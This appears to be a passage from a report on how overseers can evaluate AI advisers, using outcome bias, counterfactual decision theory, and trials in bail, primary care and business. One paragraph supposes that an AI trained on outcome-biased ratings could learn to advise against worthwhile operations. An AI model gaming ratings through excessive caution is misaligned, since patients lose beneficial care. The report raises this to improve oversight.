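Outcome bias affects whom people trust with the next decision. In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, 111 students imagined a partner who chose decks of cards for both of them, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. Among students whose partner tried the unknown deck first, 13 became more willing to let a winning partner choose again and 1 became less willing. For a losing partner, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing partner had chosen better, because both partners switched to the ordinary deck for the second draw, which made sense after a black card from the unknown deck but not after a red one.

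A hospital that selects its AI adviser this way would often discard a good one. In the previous section's example, patients recover 60% of the time with the good adviser and 50% of the time with the poor one. If the hospital dropped an adviser after one failure, it would drop the good adviser after the first case 40% of the time and the poor one 50% of the time. If the hospital also reacts more strongly to an AI's failures than to a doctor's, it may replace the AI with a doctor whose patients do worse.

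Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of luck, but it can take more cases than counting recoveries. Suppose raters can tell the two advisers apart only by their results, and they react to a recovery or a failure as Aiyer and colleagues' participants reacted to the physician's. The good adviser's patients recover 10 percentage points more often, and a recovery earns a rating 1.36 points higher than a failure, so the good adviser would score only about 0.14 points higher on average. Because raters also disagree among themselves, detecting that gap would take about 1,600 ratings per adviser, while comparing recovery rates directly would take about 390 cases per adviser. The ratings would add no information about the advice beyond what the recoveries provide.

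Collecting more ratings can't fix a bias that always favours the same kind of advice. The students who rated gambles gave the choice of a certain $200 a lower rating when they learned that the gamble would have won. In medicine, when an AI advises against an operation, raters never learn what the operation would have achieved, so they don't mark down excessive caution in this way. But they do find out when a patient dies in an operation that the AI recommended. An AI trained to maximise these ratings could learn to advise against operations that are worth their risk.

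The most direct precaution is to collect ratings before the raters know the result. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of how AI agents behave in games, gives its AI judge only the information available when the agent decided. Withholding the result is different from telling a judge to ignore it, a distinction that *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) draws from earlier work on bias in language models. An overseer can still count the results separately over many cases, which keeps the evidence they provide about an AI that knows more than its raters. Asking some raters to score the same advice again after seeing the result would show how large their outcome bias is.

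## Must we know what would have happened in each case, or is the average enough?

An overseer who counts results over many cases learns averages, such as 49 recoveries per 100 patients with treatment and 21 without. Statisticians disagree about whether a good decision needs anything more. Philip Dawid has argued for more than two decades that averages are enough. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think a decision-maker should also ask how many people a treatment helps and how many it harms, which no one can work out from averages alone.

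### The case for averages

*Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) calls counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for working out the likely effects of an action, because nobody can test assumptions about counterfactual outcomes.

Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, shows how to choose without them. Someone with a headache is deciding whether to take two aspirins. They need a probability distribution for how long the headache will last if they take the aspirins, and another for how long it will last if they don't. They decide how bad each outcome y would be, which gives a loss L(y), and pick the option with the lowest expected loss:

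expected loss of an option = sum over all outcomes y of L(y) × (probability of y under that option)

Each distribution describes only one option, so the calculation never uses the chance that this headache would last one hour with aspirin and three hours without it. Learning that chance therefore couldn't change the choice. In the running example, if a failure to recover counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.51 with treatment and 0.79 without, so the rule is to treat. Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

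### How many patients does the treatment help, and how many does it harm?

In Mueller and Pearl's version of the example the disease is deadly, so patients who don't recover die. Take 100 of these patients. Let b be the number who would survive only with the treatment, and h the number who would survive only without it. The trial gives the totals in this table but none of the four inner cells:

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
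| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would survive if treated | 49 − b | b | 49 |
| Would die if treated | h | 51 − h | 51 |
| Total | 21 | 79 | 100 |

The left column has to add up to 21, so 49 − b + h = 21, which means b − h = 28. No cell can be negative, so h is at least 0 and b is at least 28. Likewise, 49 − b is at least 0, so b is at most 49 and h is at most 21. The treatment therefore helps between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0% and 21%. These ranges are called bounds. They contain all the values consistent with the data, and even a trial with unlimited patients wouldn't narrow them.

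If a lottery decides who gets treated, b of every 49 treated survivors would have died without the treatment, and that share is again between 57% and 100%.

The true value within that range depends on why some patients survive and others don't. If survival is partly pure chance and no hidden trait separates one patient from another, the two potential outcomes are independent. A formula in Watson and Beckers then puts the share of treated survivors who would have died without treatment at 79%, equal to the untreated death rate. But they also prove that allowing for chance doesn't narrow the bounds without a further assumption, such as the one about hidden traits.

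### Adding a survey to the trial

Mueller and Pearl narrow the bounds with a second source of data. In their invented example, the trial gives almost identical results for men and women. A survey covers 2,000 men and 2,000 women who were free to take the drug or avoid it, and 70% of each sex took it. The survival rate among men was 70% both for those who took the drug and for those who avoided it. Among women, 27% of those who took it survived, compared with 70% of those who avoided it.

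In the survey, 70% of men took the drug and 70% of those survived, so men who took it and survived make up 49% of all men. The trial shows that 49% of all men would survive on the drug. The men who chose it and survived account for that whole 49%, so every man who avoided the drug would have died on it. That includes the avoiders who survived, who make up 21% of all men. They also account for every man who would survive without the drug, so the men who took it and survived would have died without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

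The women's figures lead to the opposite extreme. Women who avoided the drug and survived make up 21% of all women, which again accounts for everyone who would survive without it. Women who took it and survived make up 18.9%. To reach the 48.9% survival found in the trial, all of the 30% who avoided the drug would also have to survive if they took it. So the drug harms no women and saves 27.9% of them.

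This calculation assumes that the drug works the same way on people who choose it as on people assigned to it, and that the trial and the survey cover the same population. The answers are exact only because the numbers are unusually convenient. If 60% of the men who took the drug had survived instead of 70%, the data would show only that the drug harms between 14% and 21% of men. If 71% had survived, the survey would have contradicted the trial.

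### Where the two views recommend different actions

Dawid's rule is to treat both sexes, since the drug raises everyone's chance of survival by 28 percentage points. Mueller and Pearl say that a woman should have no hesitation, while a man faces a real decision because the drug may kill him. They don't say how much weight he should give to that. One way to find out when it would matter is to subtract a penalty λ for each patient the treatment harms:

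score = b − h − λh = 28 − λh

With 21 men harmed, the score falls below zero when λ exceeds 28/21, or 1.33. Watson and Beckers's case study of this dispute includes the same break-even figure. A doctor with λ = 2, for whom killing one patient outweighs saving two, would withhold the drug from men and give it to women. If this doctor had only the trial, the score could be anywhere from 28 to −14, so the rule would not determine whether to give the drug.

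Dawid and Senn object that such a rule leads to more deaths. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 979 people survive if doctors treat everyone, and 699 survive if they treat only the women. No rule using the same information can save more people than choosing the option with the higher survival rate for each group.

However, treating every man isn't the best policy either. In the survey, where men chose for themselves, 70% survived. Women did worse when they chose, with 39.9% surviving instead of the 48.9% who survive when all are treated. A doctor who treated all the women and let the men decide would have 1,189 survivors out of 2,000. Averages are enough to discover this, as long as the doctor includes each man's preference in his file. Men who want the drug survive 70% of the time with it and never without it, and the reverse is true for men who don't want it.

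Critics of Mueller and Pearl have worked out this approach in general. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) combines trial and survey data by recording which treatment each patient intended to take, and proves that the average effect of treating everyone, compared with another rule, is a lower bound on the probability of harm. Treating every man leads to 51 deaths per 100 and letting men choose leads to 30, so treatment must harm at least 21 per 100, the same figure Mueller and Pearl reached through counterfactuals. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) argues that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm and lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

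Mueller and Pearl's stronger point may be about research. If researchers know that a drug kills a fifth of men, they have a reason to look for a marker that identifies those men. They couldn't tell from an average effect of 28 points that such a marker might exist. Once they find it, a doctor needs only the average effect within each marker group.

### Is causing a death worse than failing to prevent one?

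Someone who gives extra weight to harm can accept Dawid and Senn's count of survivors and still reject their conclusion. On this view, it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to fail to save one, and "do no harm" limits what doctors may do to maximise recoveries.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that such values can be coherent. An ordinary utility depends on the option taken and its result. A counterfactual utility also depends on what would have happened under the other options, so it can rate a death the treatment caused as worse than one it failed to prevent. Koch et al. say that a statistician's job is to find the best decision for a given set of values, and that choosing the values is up to the decision-maker.

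The distinction requires someone to say which option is the default. If men start without the drug, giving it to them kills 21 in 100 and saves 49. If doctors already give it to every man, withdrawing it kills 49 and saves 21. The doctor with λ = 2 would neither start the treatment nor stop it, although a man's chances of survival are the same in both situations.

Koch and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who used Russian roulette to make counterfactual utility look absurd. A player must choose between a game that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a life saved by choosing the safer game counts for half as much as a life saved by choosing the deadlier one. If the two games are independent, then in 6 of 42 cases the safer game saves a player the other would have killed, and in 5 of 42 it kills a player the other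 would have spared. Half of 6 is less than 5, so counterfactual utility favors the deadlier game.

Koch and colleagues answer that the same numbers look reasonable in a bail hearing. Suppose 6/7 of defendants avoid rearrest if the judge sets cash bail, and 5/6 if the judge releases them without it. If each defendant's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome under release, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably care more about the 12%, because the state's coercion caused those rearrests. But the recommendation to release depends on the independence assumption, which no data can confirm. Given the two rates, bail could cause a rearrest for anywhere from 0% to 14% of defendants, and the rule favours release only if the true figure is above 2.4%.

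Another objection is that counterfactual preferences can be circular. Suppose treatment A leads to a health score of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B to 1, 6 or 8, and C to 3, 5 or 7. If the results are independent, A beats B in 5 of the 9 possible combinations, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. An overseer who always preferred the likelier winner of a pair could never settle on a treatment, while one who compared averages would rank all three equally, since each has a mean of 5. Koch and colleagues show that the circularity disappears if the decision-maker values all the options together instead of in pairs, but the ranking of A and B may then depend on C.

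### What a trial can estimate

A trial can always estimate the average of a counterfactual utility if the utility is additive, meaning that it assigns a separate value to each option's result and adds those values. That average depends only on how often each result occurs under each option. According to Koch and colleagues, only additive utilities have this property. A harm-averse overseer's extra penalty for harm isn't additive, because it applies only when a patient would survive without the treatment and die with it.

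This supports much of Dawid's position. When there are only two options, every additive counterfactual utility ranks advice rules in the same order as some ordinary utility. So when an overseer is judging advice on whether to treat, an ordinary utility works as well as any values that a trial can evaluate. If the overseer instead uses values that truly single out harm, the trial may supply only bounds. With three or more options, additive utilities can express preferences that no ordinary utility can.

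Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, apply additive utilities to bail. Courts often use a risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested after release but not whether bail would change that. A triage score also considers the result under bail, which divides defendants into four groups:

| Group | If released | If the judge sets cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | no rearrest | no rearrest |
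| Preventable | rearrest | no rearrest |
| Backlash | no rearrest | rearrest |
| Hopeless | rearrest | rearrest |

Imai and colleagues use data from a randomised trial in Utah, where some judges' files included a formula's recommendation and others did not. In 52.7% of the cases without it, the judge set cash bail although the formula favoured release. Police later rearrested 14% of these defendants. Each of the other 86% was either safe, meaning release would also have avoided a rearrest, or preventable, meaning it would not have, and nobody can tell which from the result. A judge who regrets needless bail would value bail less for the safe ones. An additive utility can include that regret by subtracting an amount for each safe defendant given bail. Researchers can then estimate the average regret without knowing which defendants were safe, provided they can account for everything that influenced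 the judges' decisions. Utah's judges choose among release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail, so additive utilities can yield new conclusions here.

### Errors the AI causes and errors it fails to prevent

For an AI adviser, the natural default is the user working alone. An error that the user would have made anyway is one the AI failed to prevent. An error that the user would have avoided without the AI is one it caused. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, separate the two in what they call a counterfactual outcomes matrix. Their illustrative figures for clinicians who read scans for cancer work out as follows for 1,000 patients:

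| | Right with or without AI | Right only with AI | Wrong only with AI | Wrong with or without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 patients with cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 800 patients without cancer | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

Clinicians miss 40 cancers with the AI and 55 without it. By the same reasoning that gave the bounds for the drug, those totals alone are consistent with the AI causing anywhere from 0 to 40 misses. But here we can fill in the inner cells. Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on how anyone reads the scan, so once the truth is known, the only missing entry is what the clinician would have concluded alone. The clinician can record that before seeing the AI's reading. Lehner and Yeo point out that asking afterwards is impractical, since nobody can forget what the AI has shown them.

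Without such a record, overseers are likely to see a distorted sample of these cases, because a missed cancer usually leads to a review and a correct diagnosis almost never does. Lehner and Yeo suppose that reviewers discover 80% of the misses the AI causes and 1% of the cancers it helps to find. Reviewers would then discover 32 misses for every success, although the AI actually helps to find 2.5 cancers for each one it causes a clinician to miss. Lehner and Yeo also subtract utility for the consequences of a discovered miss, such as a malpractice suit. With these consequences included, the hospital's expected utility falls from 0.18 without the AI to 0.15 with it, although the diagnoses alone would have raised it to 0.40.

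They see the same pattern in what happened to Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco. A 2023 study found that the cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers of similar taxis. About a week later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver would probably not have done that. California withdrew the company's licence, although the accident was consistent with the safety figures.

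A hospital can reduce the errors an AI causes by changing how clinicians use it. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, clinicians accept the AI's confident findings of cancer but ignore its confident all-clears and read those scans themselves. The cost of AI-caused errors to the hospital falls to about zero, and the diagnoses are still better than those of the AI or the clinicians alone. This protects against cancers being missed because of the AI, but the hospital also loses the benefit of the AI's correct all-clears.

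### Which kinds of oversight need the individual case?

A board deciding whether to adopt an advice rule can mostly rely on averages, estimated separately for each kind of patient. In the cancer example, 40 missed cancers are better than 55, however many of the 40 the AI caused. A board that gives extra weight to misses the AI caused would also need the matrix. But considering only missed cancers, it would reject the AI only if it gave each miss the AI caused more than 2.5 times the weight of each miss the AI prevented.

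Compensation raises a different question, which Dawid has never claimed that averages can answer. Dawid (2014) distinguishes the effects of causes, which matter when choosing, from the causes of effects, which matter when a court assigns responsibility for something that has already happened. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, complains that Dawid's framework for decisions leaves the second kind out. For patients whom a lottery assigned to treatment or no treatment, the trial in the running example gives these answers:

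| What happened | Question | Probability that the answer is yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| treated and survived | Would the patient have died without treatment? | 57% to 100% |
| treated and died | Would the patient have survived without treatment? | 0% to 41% |
| not treated and died | Would treatment have saved the patient? | 35% to 62% |

Civil courts commonly ask whether something was more likely than not to have caused an injury. By that standard, the family of a treated patient who died would lose, because the probability that the treatment caused the death can't exceed 41%. If an AI had advised against treatment and the patient died, even a trial with unlimited patients couldn't settle the case, because the range of possible probabilities includes 50%.

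Mueller and Pearl's survey would settle it, but the answer depends on how the patient came to be untreated. If a lottery withheld the drug and the patient died, the probability that the drug would have saved them is 62% for a man and 35% for a woman. If the patient refused the drug and died, the probability is 100% for a woman but zero for a man, because every man who avoided the drug would have died even if he had taken it. A court would therefore need to know both the recovery rates and whether the AI's advice changed the patient's or the doctor's mind.

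Blame also depends on what the adviser knew. If the trial was the only evidence available, advising a man to take the drug was right even if it killed him, though his family might still deserve compensation under a scheme that pays for harm without fault. An adviser is to blame for a death only if the advice was poor when given and the person would have lived had they not followed it.

Incident reviewers need to know whether the AI's advice caused an error even when nobody is at fault, because the remedy depends on it. If clinicians would have missed a cancer without the AI too, the hospital needs a better AI or better training. If they missed it because they deferred to the AI, the hospital needs to change how they use the AI it has. Hindsight bias makes reviewers likely to believe that a competent clinician would have seen the tumour, so a reading recorded before the AI gives its advice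 is much better evidence than anyone's later opinion. For a treatment decision, a similar record would show what the doctor would have done without the AI, but the patient's outcome under that choice would still be known only within bounds.

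## What can randomised trials of AI advice show?

An overseer can estimate the average effect of an AI's advice with a randomised trial, in which chance decides which cases get the advice.

Trials are hard to arrange for some decisions. A court that randomised bail itself, for example, would be jailing people at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that avoids this by randomising only whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The judge still decides every case, so the design works even where the law requires a human to make the final decision.

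A trial that randomises whether judges see the advice measures the effect of showing it, which can differ from the effect of following it. If judges ignore excellent advice, the trial will find no benefit. A court deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to know that, but the result doesn't show that the advice was poor.

### What the design assumes

Every case must have some chance of getting the advice and some chance of not getting it, and only chance and the recorded facts of the case may affect which happens. The defendant also mustn't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, because the method assumes that the advice affects the result only through the judge's decision. A defendant who heard that a computer had rated him dangerous might behave differently whatever the judge decided. Researchers can meet all these conditions when they set up the trial.

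Randomised trials also rely on the assumption that advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in other cases, which is harder to ensure. A judge who sees the tool's scores in half of all hearings may start to apply similar criteria in the other half, and the trial would then understate the effect of the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this assumption more believable.

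The researchers don't need to know why the judge released one defendant and not another. This is a big advantage, since judges hear things that no dataset contains.

### How to count a change in errors that nobody sees

Suppose a judge must either release or detain each defendant, and we score the decision by what the defendant would do if released:

| | Would not reoffend if released | Would reoffend if released |
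| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge releases | correct | missed risk (false negative) |
| Judge detains | needless detention (false positive) | correct |

The court can eventually count the released defendants who reoffended, but it can't tell whether any particular detention was needless, because it never learns what the detained defendant would have done if released. It can still work out how much the advice changed the number of needless detentions.

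Take an invented trial with 1,000 hearings in each group. Let N be the number of defendants in a group who wouldn't reoffend if released. Nobody knows N, but chance formed the groups, so apart from sampling error it is the same in both. Each of these N people was either released or needlessly detained:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 700 | 650 | −50 |
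| Released and reoffended (missed risks) | 140 | 110 | −30 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 540 | −20 |
| Needlessly detained | N − 560 | N − 540 | +20 |

If N is 600, the judge needlessly detained 40 people without the advice and 60 with it. If N is 800, the figures are 240 and 260. The change is 20 in either case, because N cancels out when we subtract. (One line of the published derivation has the sign of this change reversed, but the theorem after it is correct, as is the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.)

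So the advice leads to 30 fewer missed risks and 20 more needless detentions. To combine them, the overseer has to decide how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed risk. If it counts ℓ times as much:

change in total loss = −30 + 20ℓ

With ℓ = 1, the advice prevents 10 errors per 1,000 hearings. If ℓ is more than 1.5, the advice does more harm than good. The trial can't establish which value of ℓ is right, but people who disagree about the value can still agree on whether the advice helps, as long as their values are all on the same side of 1.5.

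With 1,000 hearings per group, the 95% confidence interval for the total change in errors runs from about 72 fewer to about 52 more. Because of this chance variation, an overseer who saw these results couldn't be confident that the advice helped, even with ℓ = 1.

### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. The scores lead to a recommendation of either cash bail or release without it. Cash bail isn't the same as detention, since some defendants pay and go free, so a false positive here is a needless demand for bail.

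Imai dates the randomisation from mid-2017 to 2019. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases enrolled, and its authors present it as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final result. The preprint gives these figures:

| | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge departed from the tool | 30.1% | 24.5% |
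| Released although the tool recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Set bail although the tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Set bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations more often when the judge saw them. The share of defendants who had to pay bail hardly changed, because the judge became harsher towards some and more lenient towards others.

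These changes didn't make the decisions measurably more accurate. The researchers found no significant change in missed risks, needless bail or total errors, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also didn't find that the judge reliably overrode the tool when it was wrong. But the groups were about the size of those in the invented trial, so the study could easily have missed a real change of a few percentage points.

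Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the kinds of case in which the judge should see the tool's advice. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with a warning for violent crime and fairly high scores on the other two risks. This rule would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the advice.

The error table is based only on what a defendant would do if released. If bail itself leads some people to commit crimes, as in the "backlash" group of the previous section, that does not appear in the table as an error. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say that using both potential outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions.

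### Why comparisons with the AI alone give only bounds

A court might also ask what would happen if the tool made the decisions by itself, but the trial had no group in which it did. The researchers know what the tool recommended in every case, but when the tool recommended release and the judge set bail, they don't know how the defendant would have behaved after release.

In the group without advice, the judge and the tool disagreed in 284 cases. The tool recommended bail for 195 defendants whom the judge released, so the court later learned whether the tool was right about them. For the other 89, the tool recommended release but the judge set bail, so nobody can tell which was right. Cases where they agreed don't affect the comparison, since both were right or both were wrong.

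Suppose that 50 of the 195 committed a new crime (an invented figure). The tool was then right about those 50 and wrong about 145, and the judge was the reverse. Among the 89, anywhere from none to all would have committed a new crime if released. If the tool had made every decision, the number of errors would have changed by:

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needless bail | +56 | +145 |
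| Missed risks | −50 | +39 |
| All errors | +6 | +184 |

With these numbers, the tool would impose needless bail more often than the judge, whatever the 89 would have done. We can't tell whether it would miss more risks. More agreement between the judge and the tool would narrow the range as a share of cases, but more hearings wouldn't. The group with advice helps narrow it because the judge set bail against a release recommendation less often in that group, which left fewer outcomes unseen.

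The real results followed the same pattern. The tool alone would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge, and its rate of missed risks wasn't clearly different. Whether it was worse overall depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. For new crimes, the published paper finds the unaided judge clearly better only if needless bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed risk. For violent crimes, which are rarer, the threshold is 0.35 in the preprint. The tool was never clearly better, even when the researchers gave needless bail a hundredth of the weight of a missed risk.

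Researchers can use the same files to test an adviser that didn't exist during the trial, as long as it can make a recommendation for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the formula's inputs to Llama3, an open language model, and asked it for a decision on each defendant. It too would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama3 is now old and was given only a short list of facts. According to Imai, the judge may also have had a police affidavit and heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. Researchers could repeat the test with a current model without holding new hearings.

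### Graded quality and patients' results

Medical researchers have begun to test whether advice from language models changes what happens to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat most patients without a physician. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with an AI system built on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The system read the patient's record as the officer filled it in, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions.

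The researchers randomised officers instead of patients, because an officer who learned something from the AI in one visit would probably remember it in the next. This protects the comparison better than the Dane County design, in which the same judge decided cases with and without advice. But the trial needed about 50% more patients, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

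Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

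The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The within-clinic estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the AI's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

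Experts' ratings of the care improved much more clearly. When family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher with the AI for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), also used reviews of patient records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a similar system.

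Better care may not have been able to reduce failures much, because about 98% of patients did well without the AI, and two weeks is too short to see most of the benefit of, say, controlling someone's blood pressure. But the grades may also make the AI look better than it is, because the reviewers judged the written record and the officers could copy the AI's suggestions into it.

A study in Kano, Nigeria, allows a more direct check of such grades. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read an AI's feedback and then revised the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Three academic doctors also rated some of the plans from the written notes alone.

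Every patient had a plan from before the feedback and one from after it. The trial randomised only the order in which the physician read the two plans, not access to AI advice. It records what the clinician would have decided without the AI, as Lehner and Yeo recommend. It can't show patients' results under either plan because, for ethical reasons, the AI's advice never affected anyone's treatment.

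The two kinds of reviewer disagreed about how much the AI helped:

| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before AI feedback | Change after AI feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians who examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| The same physicians, selected patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Academic doctors who read the notes | the same 59 | 63% | −15.8 points |

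It is unclear which group was right. The physicians had met the patients, but the academic doctors had more training. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have known that these patients wouldn't keep up a more aggressive treatment. With only 59 patients, some of the gap could also be due to chance.

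Laboratory test results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. After the AI's feedback, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They were no better at ordering tests for the patients who turned out to have these conditions.

The health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. At Penda, reviewers rated 92% of a sample of the AI's most serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but considered the officers' choice to follow or ignore the warning justified in only 28% of cases. An overseer therefore can't assume that the people who receive AI advice will separate the good from the bad.

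### Advice that helped some business owners and hurt others

In business, the outcome that matters is easier to measure. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. The researchers randomly assigned some owners to receive a GPT-4-based AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the others to receive a standard business guide.

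On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the AI, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

The better rule would be to offer the mentor only to the owners who were already doing well, and to find out what went wrong for the others. An overseer who saw only the overall result might instead conclude that the mentor was harmless and offer it to everybody.

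### The programmers who misjudged their own speed

People can be wrong about whether an AI helped them, even on something as simple as time. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

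The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is out of date. METR started a larger trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, the trial would have understated the time saved. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble estimating how long each task had taken. METR decided to change the design, and considered shorter, more intensive experiments and data from programmers' ordinary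 work.

Users may continue to misjudge AI's effect on their work even if it stops slowing them down. The programmers believed they were faster and the Nigerian health workers thought highly of the AI, but neither impression matched what the researchers measured. An overseer needs to measure whether the advice helps, because a survey of users will only show whether they like it.

### Where trials fall short

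Models change faster than researchers can publish trials of them. PATH (2025), the non-profit that sponsored the Penda trial, announced the trial in March 2025. The last patient enrolled that July, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, when the trial's version of GPT-4o was more than a year old. The first results of the Kenyan business trial came out in 2023, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) still lists the trial's paper as forthcoming in a journal. Dane County's bail formula stays the same unless somebody rewrites it, so a slow trial can still be useful there. A hospital that uses a language model may have to assume that a new version is at least as good as the one in the trial, and the trial can't test that assumption.

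Detecting rare harms takes far more patients than most trials can enrol. At Penda, 31 patients died or went into hospital, 14 with the AI and 17 without it, and independent reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the AI. This is reassuring only about fairly common harms. If the AI caused a serious harm once in every 1,560 visits, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none among the 4,693 patients in its group. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Enrolling that many would take about two and a half years at the trial's rate.

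Advice to one person can also affect others, which can bias a trial in either direction. Penda's officers shared clinics, so those with the AI may have passed on what they learned to those without it, making the AI look less useful than it was. Competition can make an AI look more useful than it is. Suppose 200 shops have 100 customers each, and an AI advises half of the shops to cut prices. If each advised shop takes 10 customers from the unadvised ones, the advised shops end up with 110 customers each and the others with 90. The trial would show a gain of 20 customers per shop, although the advice created no new customers, and the gain would vanish once every shop had the AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising whole towns or clinics, but they then have fewer units to compare.

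Some choices can't be randomised. The Penda trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, so its results may not apply to the visits where a mistake would be most dangerous. A government that asks an AI whether to close its schools in an epidemic makes one decision for the whole country, so it has no comparison group. In many other cases a trial would be possible, but nobody ran one before people started using the advice, and the overseer has only a record of the decisions and what happened next.

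## What can be learned from records of past decisions?

A hospital, court or bank that is considering an AI adviser usually has thousands of records of past decisions and what followed them. Checking the AI's advice against those records costs far less than a trial and puts nobody at risk. But the people who made the decisions had reasons for choosing each option, and those reasons often affect the result too.

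### When doctors treat the sickest patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients with a mild form of a disease and 500 with a severe form. Its doctors treated 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, with these results (all the figures are invented):

| | Treated | Recovered with treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
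| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Both kinds of patient do better with treatment. An overseer who looked only at the totals would conclude the opposite, because 58% of treated patients recovered, compared with 70% of untreated patients. The treated group did worse overall because most of its patients were severely ill. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when whatever drove the decision (here, severity) also affects the outcome.

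If the doctors had treated everyone, 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones would have recovered, or 70% overall. If they had treated no one, 55% would have recovered. So treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, although in the raw records it appears to lower the rate by 12.

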